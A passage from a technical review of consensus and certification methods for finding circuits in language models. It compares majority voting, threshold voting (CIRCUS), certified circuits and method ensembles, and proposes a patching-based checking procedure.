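With more runs, a majority vote becomes more decisive, but an intersection loses even fairly reliable edges. Neither rule tests whether an edge matters. If a method's bias makes it select an irrelevant edge in 95% of runs, a majority vote will almost certainly keep that edge.

An intersection can also remove some kinds of edges more than others. In *Seeing Through Circuits*, Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026) repeated a circuit search with different seeds in two vision transformers. Edges leaving attention heads were notably less stable than the rest, so a strict consensus would remove a disproportionate number of them. The remaining edges may also fail to work as a circuit, as the strict five-condition core in Pythia-1.4b did.

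When Bayat Makou and colleagues combined ACDC's runs on three different datasets by majority vote, accuracy rose by about 5 percentage points. The vote hardly changed how well the edges found in one word-frequency condition helped in the others. Accuracy probably rose because ACDC sometimes drops a useful edge by accident in one run, and the other two runs restore it. Part of the gain may also come from using more data.

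Voting over new datasets can't correct for ACDC's fixed visiting order, so a vote between two interchangeable edges will be nearly unanimous.

### Voting across thresholds

*CIRCUS* (Parekh, 2026) applied the same idea to the thresholds an analyst chooses. It works on an attribution graph, which describes how the model processes a single prompt. Most of its nodes are learned features, which are units in a separate network that imitates the model's MLP blocks. Each edge is an estimate of one node's direct effect on another. The analyst prunes the graph with one threshold for nodes and another for edges.

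CIRCUS computes the graph once and prunes it with $B$ different pairs of thresholds. Each edge $e$ then has an inclusion frequency:

$$s(e) = \frac{\text{number of pruned graphs that contain } e}{B}$$

Parekh classifies an edge $e$ as core if $s(e) = 1$, contingent if $0.5 \le s(e) < 1$, and noise if $s(e) < 0.5$. The core edges form the consensus circuit. Parekh suggests reporting contingent edges as possible alternative pathways and rejecting noise.

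If the settings ran from strict to loose, each pruned graph would contain the one before it, and the core of edges common to all of them would just be the smallest graph. Parekh therefore crossed the thresholds, so that one setting keeps few nodes but many edges and another keeps many nodes but few edges. Nine crossed settings gave graphs with an average Jaccard overlap of about a third. The core matched one of the individual graphs on only 8 of 50 prompts in Gemma-2-2B and on none of 20 in Llama-3.2-1B.

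| Result with nine crossed settings | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of total absolute edge weight in the core | 81% | 89% |
| Prompts on which the core beat equally many high-influence edges | 47 of 50 | 19 of 20 |
| Prompts on which the core beat equally many random edges | 37 of 50 | 20 of 20 |

*Both comparisons use the share of edge weight retained and draw the other edges from the union of the nine graphs.*

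Oddly, random edges did at least as well as the core on 13 Gemma prompts, which casts some doubt on edge weight as a measure of quality. Parekh also reports that the core is about 40 times smaller than the union of all the pruned graphs. That ratio is consistent with a core of 625 edges, or 2.5% of the union, taken from three nested settings. If so, the core is just the smallest of the three graphs, and we can learn little from the ratio about the value of a consensus.

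A causal test on 20 prompts gave better evidence. Parekh copied the activations of the core's nodes from one prompt into another with a different answer, then measured how far the output moved towards the first prompt's answer. The shift averaged 19.4 for the core's nodes, 6.8 for the same number of random nodes and 34.2 for all nodes in the union. These results support the choice of nodes but don't test individual edges. In an approximate test of edges, the rank correlation between an edge's stability and the effect of ablating it was only 0.29.

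All the pruned graphs use the same edge weights, so an error in those weights affects every vote. Parekh acknowledges that $s(e)$ applies only to the chosen settings and carries no formal guarantee about the error rate. CIRCUS adds only 5.5% to the running time and can show that an edge doesn't depend on one arbitrary threshold, but it can't reveal an error in the original scores. The prompts were also limited to short factual completions, such as capitals and arithmetic.

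### What a stability certificate guarantees

*Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) votes across samples of prompts and adds a mathematical guarantee. Its procedure can use any discovery method. In each of 1,000 runs, it deletes each prompt with probability $p$ and applies the method to the rest. It then certifies an edge as in the circuit if there is strong statistical evidence that the edge's inclusion probability exceeds a threshold $\tau$. It certifies an edge as out if its exclusion probability exceeds $\tau$, and otherwise it abstains. The final circuit contains only the edges certified as in.

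The guarantee follows from a short argument. Suppose someone adds, removes or replaces $r$ prompts. These changes have no effect on a run that deletes all the changed prompts, which happens with probability $p^r$. The changes can therefore lower an edge's inclusion probability by at most $1 - p^r$. An edge that starts above $\tau$ stays above one half if

$$\tau - (1 - p^r) \ge \tfrac{1}{2}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5 - \tau)}{\log p} \right\rfloor$$

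Anani and colleagues used $\tau = 0.9$ and $p = 0.95$ for indirect object identification. These values give $r = 9$, so a certified edge would still appear in most runs after any nine changes to the dataset.

This is narrower than their claim that the certified circuit itself stays unchanged. With these settings, one changed prompt could lower an edge's inclusion probability from 0.91 to 0.86. Most runs would still select the edge, but 0.86 is below $\tau$, so the procedure would abstain and leave it out.

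The guarantee also doesn't cover whether the edge matters to the model, because a method that always returned the same arbitrary 100 edges would get a perfect certificate. It doesn't extend to other discovery methods, metrics or kinds of ablation either.

Large values of $r$ have another drawback. For Greater-Than, Anani and colleagues reached $r = 50$ by setting $p$ to 0.99. With 100 prompts, a sample would contain only one on average, and about 37% ($0.99^{100}$) of the samples would be empty. Each prompt appears in so few samples that changing half the dataset can't overturn the vote. But a vote among circuits found from one or two prompts each may not give the same edges as a circuit found from all 100.

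Anani and colleagues tested the procedure on GPT-2 small with EAP-IG as the discovery method. On ordinary test prompts, the certified and uncertified circuits all reached 100% accuracy, but the certified ones were smaller:

| Task | Share of edges, EAP-IG | Share of edges, certified |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | 30.0% | 12.9% |
| Indirect object identification, longer prompts | 20.0% | 12.5% |
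| Greater-Than | 4.0% | 1.0% |

These sizes somewhat favour certification, because Anani and colleagues tried nine combinations of $p$ and $\tau$ per task and broke ties in accuracy by choosing the smaller circuit. When they added distracting text to the longer prompts, the certified circuit got 91% right and EAP-IG's circuit, which had almost the same number of edges, got 85%.

They also compared certification with an ordinary majority vote over the same 1,000 runs in an image classifier. The majority vote beat a single run, and the certified circuits beat the majority vote. Leaving out components with divided votes may therefore improve a circuit, although there is no matching comparison for a language model.

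### Averaging related methods

All of these consensus circuits come from one method. Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, combined several methods for a competition that used the benchmark by Mueller and colleagues. They submitted three entries:

- the average of the edge scores from EAP, EAP-IG-inputs and EAP-IG-activations,
- an Edge Pruning mask that starts from EAP-IG-inputs scores,
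- the average of all four sets of scores.

The competition's organisers, Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, define two measures. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) summarises faithfulness across circuit sizes, and higher is better. Like faithfulness itself, it can exceed 1. The circuit–model distance (CMD) summarises the gap from a faithfulness of 1, so lower is better. The results on the private test set were:

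| Method | CPR, GPT-2 small, indirect object | CPR, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, indirect object | CPR, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, multiple choice | Average CPR | Average CMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG-inputs alone | 1.89 | 1.73 | 1.15 | 1.59 | 0.03 |
| Average of three EAP variants | 2.11 | 1.88 | 0.79 | 1.59 | 0.04 |
| Mask started from EAP-IG | 2.37 | 1.71 | 1.16 | 1.75 | 0.04 |
| Average of all four | 2.43 | 1.88 | 1.19 | 1.83 | 0.03 |

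Combining all four raised the average CPR by 0.24 but left the CMD at 0.03. Arad and colleagues suggest CPR for finding circuits that perform well and CMD for explaining the model's full algorithm. A reference circuit is meant to explain the model, so the unchanged CMD matters more here than the higher CPR.

Averaging the three EAP variants alone produced no average gain. It helped on indirect object identification but hurt on multiple choice. Mondorf and colleagues averaged these variants because all three approximate the effect of patching an edge, which makes their scores comparable. That common target also limits what averaging can correct. If every method's error has variance $\sigma^2$ and any two errors have correlation $\rho$, the average of $k$ methods has an error variance of

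$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{k}\right)$$

Averaging three methods with independent errors reduces the typical error by 42%. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the reduction is only 7%, and even an unlimited number of such methods would reduce the error by 11%, because averaging removes only the part of the error that differs between methods.

Averaging can even weaken a correct signal. In the $\min(x + y, 1)$ example, the three variants give the redundant edge scores of 0, 0 and −0.5. The mean is −0.17 because the two variants that miss the edge pull the average toward zero.

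In their entry, Nikankin and colleagues resampled the data and removed edges whose scores changed sign across samples. According to Arad and colleagues, the entry's CMD for indirect object identification in GPT-2 small was 0.02, compared with 0.03 for EAP-IG-inputs. But on multiple choice in Llama-3.1 8B it was 0.45, compared with 0.14. The entry also changed how it selected edges, so neither result isolates the effect of removing those edges.

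The leaderboard also reports scores on InterpBench, which uses small transformers with known circuits. EAP-IG-activations scored 0.81, EAP 0.73 and EAP-IG-inputs 0.71, compared with 0.44 for random selection (higher is better). The leaderboard has no InterpBench score for any of the ensembles. Such scores would help show whether combining methods recovers more of the correct edges or only produces circuits that perform better.

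### Masks that start from another method's scores

The mask that Mondorf and colleagues initialized with EAP-IG improved CPR, but it can't independently confirm EAP-IG. They ranked the edges in each layer by absolute EAP-IG score, gave higher-ranked edges a higher initial probability of staying in the circuit, and then trained the mask for 1,000 steps.

Suppose two edges are interchangeable, and EAP-IG's ranking starts one switch at 0.9 and the other at 0.1. Training favors small circuits, and turning off the second switch barely changes the output, so training will probably keep the edge that EAP-IG ranked higher. With the opposite starting values, it would probably keep the other edge, so agreement with EAP-IG reflects the starting point.

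Disagreement is more informative than agreement, because if training turns off an edge that started near 1, the mask has moved against its initial bias. But in both Qwen tasks, Mondorf and colleagues also took the sign of each final score from EAP-IG, so the mask provides no separate evidence about whether an edge helps or harms.

Gu, Nair and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework*, tied the methods together more closely. Their method first removes edges with low EAP scores, then uses the remaining scores to initialise an Edge Pruning mask. They tested it on indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, with each method removing about 94% of the edges:

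| Method | Accuracy | Logit difference | KL divergence | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 69.8% | 3.13 | – | 4 seconds |
| Edge Pruning | 77.2% | 3.48 | 0.190 | 2,921 seconds |
| Hybrid | 75.9% | 3.42 | 0.188 | 1,579 seconds |

The hybrid took 46% less time than Edge Pruning and performed almost as well. It also kept four heads that steer attention away from the repeated name, some of which EAP alone dropped at this circuit size. Gu and colleagues attribute this to their first filter, which lets weakly scored edges through to the second stage.

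The hybrid is weaker evidence of agreement, though, than a mask that only starts from another method's scores. Such a mask can still turn on an edge that started near zero, but the hybrid can't restore an edge that EAP filtered out, and neither can ACDC run on EAP's output. A lenient filter keeps edges with low scores, but it could still remove a redundant pair that EAP scores at exactly zero.

### The case for and against a substitute

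The strongest argument for a consensus is that hand-found circuits are scarce and contain errors of their own. They also rely heavily on patching, so they may share errors with the automated methods. Anyone with the code can rebuild a consensus for a new model, and its inclusion frequencies show which edges were borderline, which most hand-found references don't record.

But people who trace circuits by hand also test what each part does, as Wang and colleagues did. These tests can expose mistakes that another round of voting would repeat. In the numerical error model above, shared mistakes raised the overlap between two methods without making either more accurate.

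A biased consensus would also give higher scores to methods that share its bias. Suppose researchers scored ACDC on the copying task in Pythia-1.4b against the edges that both EAP and EAP-IG select. EAP selects only 40% of ACDC's edges, so at least about 60% of them would count as wrong. Yet ACDC's circuit performs the task, while an EAP-IG circuit of the same size almost never does.

A model may also have several valid circuits for the same task, a separate problem that better methods wouldn't solve. Suppose a model has three routes, each enough for the task, and each run finds one at random. Every run returns a working circuit, but each route appears in only a third of runs, so a majority vote keeps none of them. If there are two routes and runs find them 60% and 40% of the time, the vote keeps only the first. The second would count as noise under CIRCUS's classes, although it works equally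 well.

Voting on edges one at a time loses information about which edges occur together. Researchers could reduce this problem by first grouping similar circuits and then building a consensus within each group. This would produce several candidate circuits, which would more accurately describe a model that performs the task in more than one way but couldn't serve as a single reference.

A consensus is therefore more useful as a shortlist of edges to test than as a reference for scoring methods.

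### A checking procedure for a new task

Researchers can combine agreement with direct tests. The right-hand column refers to the three claims that agreement might support: the result is reproducible, the model's behaviour depends causally on the edges, and the circuit is unique.

| Check | Claim it supports |
|---|---|
| Run methods with different approximations, such as ACDC, EAP-IG and a mask with a random start | Reproducible and, more weakly, causal |
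| Give the circuits equal sizes and confirm that each performs the task | None by itself, but overlap is hard to interpret without it |
| Compare the overlap with chance and with each method's rerun overlap | Reproducible |
| Repeat the search with another kind of corrupted prompt | Reproducible and, more weakly, causal |
| Patch samples of agreed, disputed and rejected edges exactly | Causal, for individual edges |
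| Test the consensus circuit on held-out prompts | Causal, for the circuit as a whole |
| Search for another working circuit without the consensus edges | Unique, if thorough searches fail |

Close relatives such as EAP and EAP-IG should share one vote. Otherwise, a researcher could outvote ACDC just by adding more versions of EAP.

On the copying task in Pythia-410m, for example, ACDC's reruns share about 62% of their edges. If a mask's reruns shared 50%, the two methods would share about 56% if they differed only by noise ($\sqrt{0.62 \times 0.50}$), and about 4% by chance. An observed overlap of 54% would suggest that both methods target the same edges. An overlap of 20% would be far above chance, but the methods would still be selecting substantially different circuits. If the reruns use different prompt samples, the comparison between methods should too.

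The second corruption should remove the same information in a different way. In the copying task, replacing the first five words instead of the last five also removes the repetition, but it changes what the model computes from the first word onwards. Methods could then detect edges that matter only at early positions. An edge found with only one corruption may still be correct, but the researcher should describe it as specific to that corruption.

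Exact patching should test each sampled edge alone and, to catch redundant pairs, with random sets of other edges already ablated. The sample needs to include edges that every method rejected. Suppose the methods agree on 2,000 of Pythia-410m's 80,581 edges, dispute 3,000 and reject the rest, and a researcher tests 100 edges from each group:

| Group | Edges in the group | Tested edges that matter | Estimated edges that matter |
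|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed | 2,000 | 90 of 100 | 1,800 |
| Disputed | 3,000 | 40 of 100 | 1,200 |
| Rejected | 75,581 | 2 of 100 | About 1,500 |

The consensus contains only 40% of the estimated 4,500 edges that matter. Testing only the agreed edges would make it look better than it is, because 90% of those edges matter. The estimate of how many rejected edges matter is very uncertain (the 95% interval is roughly 200 to 5,300), so the sample from that group should be much larger than the others.

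Researchers should hold out prompts before running any method, including some with different templates. They can test the consensus circuit by ablating all other edges, then by ablating only the consensus edges, and compare both results with those for random edge sets of the same size. In the first test, only the selected edges should carry clean values, not every edge from a selected component. If the consensus performs much worse than the individual circuits, it has probably lost edges that complete its paths. Researchers can add disputed edges back, starting with those that the most methods selected, and use separate validation prompts to decide when to stop.

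None of these tests is evidence that the consensus circuit is unique. To test that, the researcher has to exclude the consensus edges, or penalise their use as Chen and colleagues did, and search again with several methods and seeds. If another circuit performs equally well under the same ablation, the researcher should report both. If no search finds one, the strength of the evidence for a unique circuit depends on how thorough the searches were.
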